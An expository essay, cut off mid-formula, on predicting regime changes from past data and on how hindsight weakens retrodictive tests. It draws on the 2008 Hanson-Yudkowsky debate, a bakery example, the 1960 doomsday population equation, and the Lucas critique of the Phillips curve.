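# Predicting regime changes from past data, and the effect of hindsight on tests of such predictions

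## The question and the terms it needs

A regime change is a lasting change in the process that produces a set of data, after which relations fitted to the earlier data no longer hold. Anyone trying to predict one has only observations from before the change, and a model can fit those observations closely and still fail afterwards. Prediction methods are also difficult to test, because researchers mostly try them on past changes, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias.

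Both difficulties came up in a short exchange on 3 December 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence (AI) theorist. They had been debating on a blog for three weeks whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange as chapter 36.

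### "Test Near, Apply Far"

In "Test Near, Apply Far", posted that day, Hanson wrote that companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, could forecast distant topics. He told them yes, but said that distant topics were the wrong ones for settling doubts about the markets. Settling those doubts, he argued, requires many similar forecasts over a short time, with other methods forecasting the same things for comparison. By the same reasoning, he thought a theory of how Newton and Einstein reached their insights should first be tested on more common cases of insight, and that people should first look for or make a new kind of matter nearby before proposing that it fills the voids between galaxies.

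"Near" in this sense means a subject with plentiful data, whatever its distance in time or space. Hanson wanted to start there because new theories and categories are very easy to invent. There are countless ways to divide up the world, and a division becomes credible by giving insight that others do not easily give. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, summarized the post as a rule that abstractions should "pay their rent here, or at least nearby".

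Yudkowsky replied with two historical cases. He first asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions that someone could have tested beforehand. He then called that autumn's financial crisis a "black swan", but not a very black one, since some people had predicted it well enough to make money. He asked whether someone could have done so by following Hanson's advice, and if so, how.

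Hanson answered only about human intelligence. He wrote that it was very hard to say what nearby evidence would have been available to hypothetical creatures who knew the Earth's history up to that point. Some possible creatures might well not have had enough evidence to do a decent job of prediction.

This is a real concession, because a forecaster who follows the rule learns which abstractions to trust but has no assurance that they are enough, and before the largest changes they may give her no useful expectations. Yet Yudkowsky's case does not show that an observer with looser standards would have done better. A few of the untested ideas available to such an observer might have led her to expect a species that would build cities, but far more would have led her to expect something else. She would have needed a way to pick out the right ones, and Hanson complained that people who reason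 about distant matters seldom have one.

### How much vetting is enough

The next day Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument. Yudkowsky had written of abstractions "verified" by history, and Hanson objected that verification is a very high standard and that he had asked only for the lower ones, to "vet and validate". On this reading, vetting is a matter of degree, and a model gains credibility as people test it against data and rival models. Hanson pointed to growth theory, where hundreds of researchers had done this full-time for decades.

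Whether an abstraction is vetted is a matter of degree, so Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a threshold. Hanson had himself written a paper on economic growth with machine workers, which extended a standard growth model to conditions that nobody had observed. Yudkowsky asked how many new assumptions would be fatal, and how many new terms an old equation could take before it became an unvetted abstraction. Without a stated criterion, he argued, people would call models unvetted mainly when they disliked the conclusions. Hanson defended his choice of model, one of the simplest in the field, in which productivity rises with the quantity of practice, but he did not name a threshold.

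By 8 December they were disputing who should judge. Hanson thought that the specialists who had spent decades on models of total growth were in the best position. Yudkowsky found this hard to accept because those specialists had experience only with humans, and the question was what would happen once the workers were something else. They discussed having an economist colleague of Hanson's act as referee, but Yudkowsky first wanted to know whether Hanson had already talked the issue over with him. The underlying difficulty is that decades of testing raise confidence in a model under the conditions in which people tested it, and a regime change by definition departs from some of those conditions.

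Hanson came back to the subject in a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*. Abstractions drop detail, he wrote there, and the reliability of inferences drawn from them varies with context in complex ways. In exchange they make reasoning faster and let people carry understanding from well-known cases to less-known ones. He thought that educated people trust them too much, because schools and employers reward the ability to handle abstract ideas more than the ability to notice when such ideas have stopped working. His suggestions for vetting are modest:

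- look for examples and see whether the abstract claim holds in them;
- look for patterns in the examples and ask which abstractions fit;
- where one abstraction includes another, apply both and compare the results;
- where a claim implies a symmetry, check that the symmetry is there.

He added that there is no general method of vetting and that each academic field teaches its own tests. His main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that they involved too little vetting. A reader who commented on *Vet Abstractions* agreed that vetting is needed but distrusted the people who would do it. The reader argued that respected scholars ran medicine before the twentieth century and physics before the seventeenth, and got most of it wrong. In the reader's view, these fields improved when they were tied more closely to things anyone could check, such as experimental data or proofs.

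### A bakery and its rival

An invented example is enough to fix the terms. Suppose that a district has one bakery, and that the owner writes down how many loaves she sells on an average day in each month. After 24 months she finds that a straight line comes within three loaves of every figure:

S = 200 + 2t

Here S is loaves per day and t is the number of the month. The line is an **abstraction**, a simplified description that keeps only some features of the cases it covers. It includes the date and the sales but leaves out the customers, the price of flour and the empty shop across the street. The customers are the **underlying causes** of the trend, meaning the people, machines or mechanisms whose behaviour produces it. At the start, 400 households lived near the bakery, and four more arrive each month. Each household buys half a loaf a day, so daily sales start at 200 loaves and rise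 by two every month.

A model's **in-sample fit** is how well it matches the data used to build it, which here are the 24 figures. To check the line further, the owner leaves it unchanged and compares it with her sales over the next six months. This is an **out-of-sample test**, a comparison with data she did not use to build the model. The line gives 250 loaves for month 25 and 260 for month 30, and her sales again come within three loaves.

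At the start of month 31, a second bakery opens across the street and takes 40 per cent of her trade. The line gives 262 loaves for that month, but she sells about 157. For month 36 the line gives 272, and she sells about 163. The first thirty months belong to one **regime**, a period in which one stable process produces the data. The later months belong to another, and the rival's opening is the **regime change**. If roadworks had closed the street for a week, her sales would have dipped and then returned to the line, so that would not have been a regime change.

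The owner reasonably tested her line on out-of-sample data, and it passed, but all six months of that data came from the regime in which she had drawn it. Data can be new to a model and still come from the same conditions, and a test on such data gives no information about what happens when conditions change.

Whether an event counts as a regime change also depends on the relation that one has fitted. Suppose that the owner had written

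S = 0.5 × m × H

where H is the number of households and m is her share of their custom. The rival's arrival then lowers m from 1 to 0.6, and the equation holds before and after. A description closer to the underlying causes can survive a change that breaks a cruder one. For thirty months, though, m stood at 1. Nothing in her own records could have told her that m was worth including, or how far it would fall. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, about financial models in which there was no way even to ask what would happen if property prices went down.

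Suppose that in month 36 the owner builds a new model that includes competitors, and derives from it the drop in sales she has already seen. This is a **retrodiction**, the derivation of a past event from a model. To make this look more like forecasting, she can give the model only the figures up to month 30 and have it produce the figures for the next six months. This is a **backtest**, a retrodiction that imitates forecasting by giving the model only data from before a chosen date. The cut-off keeps the later sales figures out of the calculation, but the model still reflects her knowledge of what happened, because she included competitors in response to one that had hurt her sales.

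### Continuation, break and aftermath

People who argue about regime changes often fail to separate three questions that need different evidence: whether the old relation will continue, whether it will break, and what will follow the break.

Ordinary statistics handles continuation best. Thirty months of steady sales are good grounds for expecting a similar thirty-first month if the process stays the same, but the figures cannot guarantee that it will. Evidence of a break usually lies outside the series. The owner would have learned more about month 31 from a "let" sign on the shop across the street, with a baker's name under it, than from any refinement of her line. To estimate how much trade she would lose, she would also have needed to know what happened to bakers in other districts when a rival opened, though even a thorough survey of those bakers would not have revealed that a rival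 was coming to her own street.

So a forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong or silent about the others, and success on one is little evidence for claims about the rest. The people who made money from the 2008 crisis had to be right that prices would fall, and roughly when, but they didn't need to predict what the economy would be like afterwards. Yudkowsky's example of human intelligence demands far more, because Hanson took it to involve both anticipating and describing the arrival of humans, and a description of humans is mostly a description of the aftermath.

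The distinction also shows where Hanson and Yudkowsky differed. Both expected a break from the growth rates of 2008, and they spent most of their debate on what would follow it, where past data constrain an answer least. Hanson drew on earlier jumps in the growth of the world economy and expected another within about a century. The economy would then have a doubling time of between a week and a month, and many firms and machines would share the gains. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull far ahead of everyone else. He declined to predict its course mathematically because he thought small irregularities would grow too large along the way.

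### Why a retrodicted success counts for less

In both of his cases, Yudkowsky demands a retrodiction. He described the case about human intelligence as a way of testing Hanson's "abstraction about abstractions". How much could a good answer have proved?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to reckon it. The odds that a model is sound, after it succeeds in a test, are the odds beforehand multiplied by

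P(success | the model is sound) / P(success | the model is unsound)

If we think a model has a one in five chance of being sound, the odds that it is sound are 1 to 4. Suppose a sound model would forecast a regime change correctly 80 per cent of the time, and an unsound one would do so by luck 10 per cent of the time. The sound model is 8 times as likely to be correct, so a correct forecast raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent. In a retrodiction, the builder already knows the outcome and can adjust the model until it matches. If sound models then always succeed and unsound ones succeed 95 per cent of the time, the ratio is only about 1.05, and a success raises the probability from 20 per cent to about 21. Even if the event and the model's output are the same in both tests, the retrodiction is weaker evidence because an unsound model can pass it more easily.

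This can happen without anyone cheating, simply because abstractions are easy to invent, as Hanson remarks. If an analyst tries ten unsound models on a past crisis, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of fitting it by accident, the chance that at least one fits is about 65 per cent, and she will write up the one that does. Genuine forecasts have a similar problem when many people make them. Some investors profited in 2008, but we can learn little about their methods from this until we know how many others had bet on a crash in earlier years and lost.

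A retrodiction still has some value, because a model's failure to reproduce a change its builder already knows about is strong evidence against the model. A success counts for more when the builder fixed the model before the event, or made it for another purpose and left few parts free to adjust, because an unsound model is then less likely to pass.

The safest remedy is a **dated forecast**, a prediction recorded before the outcome with a date and a rule for scoring it. The scoring rule matters as much as the date. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong about fifteen years after the two men's debate, assessed predictions they had made in passing and for which there was now strong evidence. The reviewer judged that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that his policy of relying on abstractions with proven predictive power looked "pretty good". Both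 men had made these predictions in advance and in public, but mostly without saying what would count as a hit. Yudkowsky had expected that different AI systems would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. The reviewer ruled against him on this, but some commenters who looked at the same fifteen years of research would have ruled in his favour. Another commenter distinguished the forecaster's skill from the astrologer's skill of writing things that later readers will take for correct predictions.

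## Why a good fit to the past leaves the future open

Several models usually fit a record of past observations about equally well, and they can predict different values for the years after it ends. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. A forecaster can rule out the models that fit the record badly, but she may have many left to choose from.

Yudkowsky addressed this problem in "Underconstrained Abstractions", the post under which he and Hanson argued about vetting. He thought it misleading to call an abstraction "verified" by history when other abstractions would fit the same history. He wrote that the problem is worse for surface phenomena that result from many moving parts than for highly regular things such as atoms.

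### Detail that the data never tested

His main example came from economics. Theories of endogenous growth try to explain improvements in productivity from within the economy, where older theories took them as given. In an early version, people produce new ideas by combining old ones. If they have N ideas and combine them three at a time, the number of possible combinations is

N! / (3! (N − 3)!)

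Ten ideas give 120 combinations of three, a hundred give 161,700, and a thousand give about 166 million. Nobody could explore them all, so economists who use the theory conclude that the pace of progress depends more on how many people are exploring than on the supply of ideas.

Yudkowsky objected that this conclusion needs only one premise, that there are more ideas than people to exploit them. Growth figures can test that premise, but not the formula. If ideas combined two or five at a time, they would still far outnumber the people available, and the theory would match the figures just as well. He thought economists should state the premise and leave out the combinatorics. He also doubted the premise, because friends of his in venture capital would have laughed at the notion that really good ideas are unlimited.

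A commenter asked whether this made the whole field useless as a source of abstractions, or whether Yudkowsky's own abstractions were just as good. Yudkowsky replied that endogenous growth was only an example and might well be a fine theory, but that anyone using an abstraction should know which parts of it the data constrain. This matters most when conditions change. If there were so many researchers that they began to run short of ideas, the number of combinations would start to affect growth, and the earlier record would give no information about whether the formula was right. Yudkowsky had a similar doubt about Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which one can describe as a function of time, investment or researchers' effort.

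### One estimate, two dates

People who agree on an abstraction can still disagree about how to apply it to the future. Yudkowsky's example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who suggested in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that a computer performing 10 trillion calculations per second might do everything a human brain does. Moravec then extrapolated the growth of computing power to estimate when such machines would arrive. Yudkowsky complained that Moravec wrote at length about how much computing the brain does, but much less about whether an AI would need the same amount, or whether the first supercomputer of that size was the right machine to base the date on. Yudkowsky said that Moravec's calculations implied AI should have existed by about 2008, and that the supercomputers of that year were larger than Moravec had expected.

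One commenter thought this misrepresented Moravec. *Mind Children* contains the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028, and its curves show enough computing power for practical human-level AI by about 2030. In his later book *Robot*, Moravec moved that date to about 2025. The commenter added that few people would buy a ten-million-dollar machine that only matched a person, since hiring a person costs less, but more people would buy one for a thousand dollars.

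The choice between those two machines is enough to explain the disagreement. Ten million dollars is 10,000 times a thousand dollars, and if the price of computing halves every 18 months, it takes about 20 years to fall that far. So the commenter was right that Moravec's date had not yet failed, but the case still supports Yudkowsky's broader claim, because the same estimate of the brain's computing power and the same trend give dates two decades apart. Another comment suggested that Moravec could always add the condition that someone must first find the right 10 trillion calculations. That would make his prediction hard to refute.

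### The population equation of 1960

One model of world population fit past data closely but later failed. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published it in *Science* in November 1960, in a paper called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to repeat one another.

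Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. In the simplest model of this kind, the growth rate per head falls in a straight line as numbers rise, and the population follows an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at a ceiling. The model had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different because they communicate and form coalitions, so that a larger population could be better at overcoming hazards and improving its living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate per head rise with the number of people, N:

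dN/dt = a N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is

N = K / (T − t)^k

Here t is the date, and a, k and K are constants. T is the date at which T − t reaches zero and N becomes infinite, which the three authors called "doomsday". (Some later accounts write the first exponent as 1 + k, which makes little difference when k is close to 1.)

The reason N becomes infinite is easiest to see when k is exactly 1. The equation is then dN/dt = aN², which means that 1/N falls by the same amount every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, T, when N becomes infinite. Each doubling of N on this curve, a hyperbola, takes half of the time that remains before T. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, because its doublings all take the same time.

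The authors estimated the constants by least squares, the standard method of making the deviations between a curve and the data as small as possible:

- T = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The typical deviation from the estimates was about 7 per cent. 0.87 of the way through a year is mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. The exact day was a joke, according to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

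The paper also considers how accurately people in earlier periods could have predicted doomsday from the evidence they had. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own error is given as about ten years. These are backtests, but they measure accuracy against the paper's own estimate of T, because no doomsday had occurred. The shrinking errors are evidence that the estimate settled down as data accumulated, but they don't show whether the population would keep growing in the same way. The margin of 5.5 years has the same limitation, since it covers the scatter of the population estimates around the curve but not the possibility that the curve would stop applying.

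They were also reassured that they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. That figure is right for calendar time, since 2026 is 68 years after 1958, but in those 68 years the population in the equation rises from under three billion to infinity. The equation also does badly for the past. It dates the first human being to about 200 billion years ago, although the astronomy of their day put the universe's age at some 24 billion years. They accepted that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the remote past, but they concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations.

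### Thirty years ahead of schedule

For 1960, the equation gives 2.79 billion people. There were 66.87 years left, 66.87 to the power 0.99 is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The table compares this and later values with the actual population, based on the round-number milestones in Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021). The actual figures for 2000 and 2020 are interpolated, and the 2020 figure uses Yakovenko's figure of 8.06 billion for 2023.

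| Year | 1960 equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |

Critics attacked the paper at once, and *Science* printed their letters in two batches in 1961. Umpleby lists these letters and the later exchanges in *Papers on World Population*. According to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), critics disliked the exotic prediction, the lack of a supporting model and the equation's "suspicious simplicity". In April 1962 the three authors published a further letter, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for a calculation from stated assumptions, and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen.

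The 1960 paper contains both a projection and a forecast. Its subtitle is a projection, since it says the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two ...". Time likewise described the paper as a calculation of what would happen if humanity avoided nuclear war and set up a cooperative world society. The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026) reports that historian Alan MacEachern compares the paper to a stage magician's trick that used an absurd conclusion to draw attention to a serious matter. But the sentence about three more generations is a forecast. The paper counts about 100 generations in two thousand years, so three more would run to about 2020, when the equation gives more than three times the actual population.

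For a long time the equation predicted world population well. It stayed on track through 1973, according to Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007), and James Serrin revisited it in *Science* in 1975 in "Is Doomsday on Target?". *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) cites a 1975 calculation that population would become infinite 54 years after 1972, which is again 2026. In 1987 Umpleby reported in *Science* that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that the equation came closer than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s.

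But the process had already changed by then. The equation assumes that more people means faster growth per head, and Bradshaw (2026) finds that this relation broke down during the 1950s and that a new phase had begun by 1962. Growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963, according to figures in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). The equation gives only 1.5 per cent for that year, rising to 2 per cent by 1977 and 3 per cent by 1994, but actual growth fell.

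This was not visible in the total population, because fast growth in the 1960s had put it well above the equation's curve, and it stayed above until the early 1990s. Serrin and Umpleby compared the equation with data that nobody had used to build it, and it passed both checks after its central assumption had failed. Checking the growth rate would have revealed the failure much earlier than checking the number of people.

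This also explains why writers disagree about when the equation failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, economist Javier Birchenall to around the 1980s and MacEachern to about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. Around that year the two differed by only a per cent or two, so whether the population was ahead or behind depends on whose figures one uses. Willms found in 2010 that the data no longer supported the model. The predicted doomsday, 13 November 2026, passed without incident.

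### Three curves through two counts

Could a more careful analyst have chosen a better curve in 1960? Suppose that she has two counts, 2 billion people in 1930 and 3 billion in 1960, and that she draws three curves which pass exactly through both:

- exponential: N = 3 × 1.5^((t − 1960)/30)
- hyperbolic: N = 180 / (2020 − t)
- logistic: N = 12 / (1 + 3e^(−0.01703(t − 1960)))

N is in billions. The hyperbola becomes infinite in 2020. Its constant, 180, is nearly the same as the one in the 1960 paper. The logistic curve levels off at 12 billion, a ceiling chosen only for illustration.

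For 1945, halfway between the counts, the curves give 2.45, 2.40 and 2.46 billion. The largest gap is under 3 per cent, less than half the typical 7 per cent deviation in the 1960 fit, so a third count of similar quality would not have helped her choose among them. The ceiling is even harder to determine, because raising it from 12 to 30 billion and redrawing the curve through the same two counts changes the 1945 figure by less than 10 million people.

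After 1960 the curves separate, slowly at first.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 4.8 | about 6.1 |
| 2011 | 6.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 7.0 |

If she had waited until 1974 or even 1987 to choose, she would have picked the hyperbola, because it was the closest of the three in both years. By 2000 it was the least accurate, and by 2011 it was almost three times too high. The exponential and this logistic curve were still only about 8 per cent apart in 2000, forty years after the last count she used, even though the exponential grows for ever and the logistic curve levels off.

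One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that a forecaster could combine the models' predictions, weighting each model by how probable she thinks it is, instead of choosing one. If she weights these three curves equally, their average for 2000 is 6.3 billion, very close to the actual population. For 2011 the average is 10.4 billion, far too high, and for 2020 it is infinite if she gives the hyperbola any weight. She could avoid the infinity by using the median. But the data up to 1960 barely distinguish the curves, so the weights would come mostly from her own judgement about how populations behave.

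### Refitting the curve

Yakovenko revisited the question with population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that 1/N falls in a nearly straight line from about 1800 to 2000, and that this line would reach zero in 2030. A hyperbola therefore fits that period well and gives a date close to the original one. It does not fit the period before about 1700, when the population followed a slower curve. Around 1700 the yearly increase in the number of people quadrupled, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

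If he is right, the 1960 equation spans an earlier regime change without showing it. The old population estimates may be part of the reason. The 1960 equation gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while Yakovenko's curve, fitted to newer estimates, gives about 190 million. Figures for the distant past are reconstructions, and a model that fits them closely can fit badly after they are revised.

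After 2000 the data leave the straight line. Yakovenko replaces it with a curve that approaches zero and then turns back:

1/N = √((T − t)² + τ²) / C

C has the same role as K, and τ, which he estimates at 32 years, sets how closely the curve approaches zero. In this model, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The forecast is useful because it could easily be proved wrong, since the peak is only 2 per cent above the 2023 figure.

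Other endings are consistent with the same data. The physicist Sergei Kapitza proposed a formula in which the yearly increase peaks at T and the population then levels off without falling. In 1996 he put that peak at about 2007, and he later moved it to 2000, after the increase had started to shrink. The News International reports that the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, half a century later than Yakovenko's peak and two billion people higher.

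Even the date of the infinity is uncertain. Yakovenko describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 with data up to 2000, and found an acceptable curve for each by adjusting the exponent. Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably nice fit even with a date around 2100. Yakovenko rejects 2040 and 2050 because his formula cannot match the data after 2000 with those dates, but that argument assumes his formula for the turn is correct.

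His curve closely follows the population totals from 1700 to 2023, but it has the same weakness as the original. It implies that the growth rate peaked in 1998, at about 1.6 per cent a year. The actual peak came 35 years earlier and was considerably higher.

### A break without a date

The equation gives an infinite population at T, which is impossible on a finite planet, so the relation behind it has to fail before then. Futility Closet takes this to be von Foerster's point, that some fundamental change must be coming if the doubling time is heading for zero. The same reasoning applies to later models that reach infinity on a finite date, such as David Roodman's model of world output. An exponential curve also becomes impossible eventually, but it doesn't give a specific date by which growth must change.

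The deadline is only the latest possible date for the break, which can come long before it. The growth rate began to fall 63 years before doomsday, and the total population fell behind the predicted curve about 33 years before. To narrow the range, Yakovenko argues that the pattern should fail once the time left is comparable with a human lifetime, because a population cannot keep changing faster than its members live and die. This argument is plausible and roughly matches what happened, but he made it after the break had happened.

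The infinity also does not determine what form the break will take. Famine, war, a gradual fall in births or a legal limit would each have kept the population finite. Predicting which would occur requires knowledge of the underlying causes, which an equation for the total leaves out. More recent models have the same difficulty. Alessio Zaccone's model includes scenarios of population collapse within 40 or 50 years, though he does not regard them as certain. He told IFLScience that the model's one parameter "does not correspond to a single measurable quantity". It combines resources, technology, pandemics, fertility and many other factors.

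Population specialists cited in Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026), a Greek news report, attribute the earlier acceleration in population growth to medicine, sanitation and food production, which let more children survive. As death rates fell, and as contraception and city life spread, families began to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his colleagues had no term in their equation for parents' decisions about how many children to have. They had wanted to cut the birth rate to about half through a deliberate system of control, and had mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. According to IBTimes UK, the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

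## When people change their behaviour: the Lucas critique

A further difficulty with economic models is that people may change their decisions in response to a policy that a government chose using the model. The economist Robert Lucas described this problem, now known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He argued that a fitted economic equation summarises the decisions people made under a particular policy, given what they expected. When the policy changes, people revise their expectations, and the old equation no longer describes what they do. A government that changes policy on the basis of such an equation can therefore cause the regime change that makes the equation fail.

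### A trade-off that depends on expectations

One of his three examples was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that an economy follows

u = 5 − 0.5(p − e)

Here u is unemployment, p is inflation and e is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages, all in per cent. When inflation matches expectations, unemployment is 5 per cent. When inflation is higher than expected, firms' prices rise faster than the wages they agreed to pay, so they hire more people.

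Suppose also that inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, and everyone has gone on expecting 2 per cent. An economist who leaves expectations out will find

u = 6 − 0.5p

This equation fits the data exactly, and it will also pass an out-of-sample test on later years if people still expect 2 per cent.

Now a government accepts 8 per cent inflation in exchange for more jobs. The fitted equation gives 2 per cent unemployment, and at first the government gets it. Then people come to expect 8 per cent inflation and bargain for wages to match. With p and e both at 8, unemployment returns to 5 per cent, but inflation remains higher than before.

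To keep unemployment at 2 per cent, the government would have to hold inflation six points above expectations. If people expect whatever inflation was the year before, that requires 8 per cent in the first year, 14 in the second and 20 in the third. If the government instead cuts inflation back to 2 per cent while people still expect 8, unemployment rises to 8 per cent until they adjust.

The economist could not have learned from the records that e mattered, because e had never varied, just as the bakery owner's share of local customers had never varied before her rival arrived.

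### The menu of 1960

A. W. Phillips published the original curve in 1958, using British wages and unemployment from 1861 to 1957. The relation he found for the years up to 1913 fitted the next four decades about as well, with minor exceptions. It therefore passed an out-of-sample test that included two world wars.

In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a rough American version, with price rises in place of wage rises, and described it as a menu of choices. They guessed that stable prices would require about 5.5 per cent unemployment, and that 3 per cent unemployment would mean prices rising by about 4.5 per cent a year.

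Later economists often wrote that Samuelson and Solow had presented the Phillips curve as stable and ready for governments to exploit. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, replies that "this is hardly so", and their text supports him. They offered the menu only for the next few years and warned that policy might shift it. A period of weak demand might improve the choices by lowering expectations, or worsen the choices by leaving more people permanently out of work. They had already noticed one shift, since American wages rose faster at the same rate of unemployment in the 1940s and 1950s than earlier in the century. But they left open whether mild inflation would speed up.

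Hoover (2015), in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, reconstructed their analysis and rejected a 2012 claim that regression estimates from the data they had should have led them to other conclusions. Humphrey (1986), in *The Early History of the Phillips Curve*, identifies three readings of the curve: a lasting trade-off that governments can exploit, a temporary one that vanishes once expectations catch up, and a mere correlation that is no use for policy even in the short run. While expected inflation barely moves, the data would look nearly the same under the first two readings.

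### Two warnings

Edmund Phelps (1967) argued for the second reading in *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*. In his model the curve shifts up by one point for every point of expected inflation, so inflation stays steady at only one rate of unemployment. If a government aims below that rate, the curve will rise. He thought policy-makers would probably respond by accepting some more of both unemployment and inflation each time, until unemployment was back where it started and inflation was "much higher than the policy-makers myopically bargained for".

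Phelps also explained why the curve had looked stable. Expected inflation had varied only over a small range, he wrote, so earlier studies had probably estimated an average of several curves. He recognised that his conclusion depended on how far the curve shifted. If it rose by less than one percentage point for each percentage-point rise in expected inflation, a lasting but steeper trade-off would remain.

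Milton Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, an address he gave on 29 December 1967, made a similar argument about a central bank that tries to hold unemployment at 3 per cent. When the bank speeds up the growth of money, spending rises, and the prices of goods go up before wages do. Labour becomes cheaper for employers, while workers think their pay has risen because they still judge it by the old prices. Employment grows until workers notice that prices have risen and ask for higher wages. Unemployment then returns to what he called its "natural" rate. Friedman concluded that there is always a temporary trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but no permanent one.

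Both men reached their warnings by reasoning from the underlying causes, the decisions of employers and workers, rather than by extending the American curve. Friedman also had a case from a different regime, Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75 per cent a year. When the government cut the rate to about 45 per cent, wages kept rising at a pace set by the old expectations, and unemployment jumped. American data from a time of fairly steady prices could not have included such an episode.

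### What happened in the 1970s

In official US figures, consumer prices rose by 1.6 per cent in 1965 and 5.5 per cent in 1969. Unemployment averaged 3.5 per cent in 1969, and inflation was about two points higher than the 1960 menu showed for that rate. By 1971 unemployment had risen to 5.9 per cent, a level at which the menu showed stable prices, but inflation was still 4.4 per cent. In 1975 inflation was 9.1 per cent and unemployment 8.5 per cent, and in 1980 they were 13.5 and 7.1 per cent. Cochrane's *Friedman 1968 at 50* (2018) describes the same sequence, in which only inflation rose until about 1970, and then inflation and unemployment were high together.

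The warnings were right about the direction of the change, and they came before it, so nobody could have adjusted the theory to fit the outcome. Friedman had stated the idea in public before his presidential address, according to Conversable Economist's *Misconceptions about Milton Friedman's 1968 Presidential Address* (2018), which summarises a paper by Edward Nelson.

Friedman offered what he called a personal judgment that the first effects of unexpectedly high inflation would last two to five years and then begin to reverse, and that full adjustment would take a couple of decades. If we count from 1965, unemployment began to rise after about five years, at the upper end of his range. The longer estimate is hard to check because inflation did not settle at a new rate.

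Phelps and Friedman said much less about how far inflation would rise. Phelps gave no figure for the eventual inflation, and Friedman said that economists had no accurate way to estimate the natural rate and that it would itself change from time to time. Neither predicted the jumps in oil prices of 1973 and 1979, which raised inflation and unemployment for reasons outside their argument. The figures for 1970 and 1971 are therefore better evidence for the theory than the more dramatic ones that followed. Both men also warned only of what would happen if a government kept pushing unemployment too low, and did not predict whether the American government would do so.

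### Why the models of the time missed it

According to Lucas, economists tested these warnings by running most of the major econometric models to see whether a permanent change in inflation would leave average unemployment unaffected, as Phelps and Friedman claimed. Every published result he knew of contradicted their claim. He argued that these tests were irrelevant, and the example can show why.

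Suppose that inflation tends to return to 2 per cent, with 60 per cent of any deviation carrying over into the next year. People who have learned this pattern will expect

e = 0.8 + 0.6p₋₁

where p₋₁ is last year's inflation. Putting this into the original equation gives

u = 5.4 − 0.5p + 0.3p₋₁

An economist includes last year's inflation to allow for slow adjustment, and estimates these numbers correctly. To find the effect of permanent inflation, she sets p and p₋₁ equal and gets u = 5.4 − 0.2p, which gives 3.8 per cent unemployment at 8 per cent inflation. The trade-off therefore appears to last. But people expected inflation to fall back towards 2 per cent only because it always had under the old policy. If policy kept inflation at 8 per cent permanently, they would learn to expect that, and unemployment would be 5 per cent.

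Lucas generalised the point. Economists who advised governments worked with models of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

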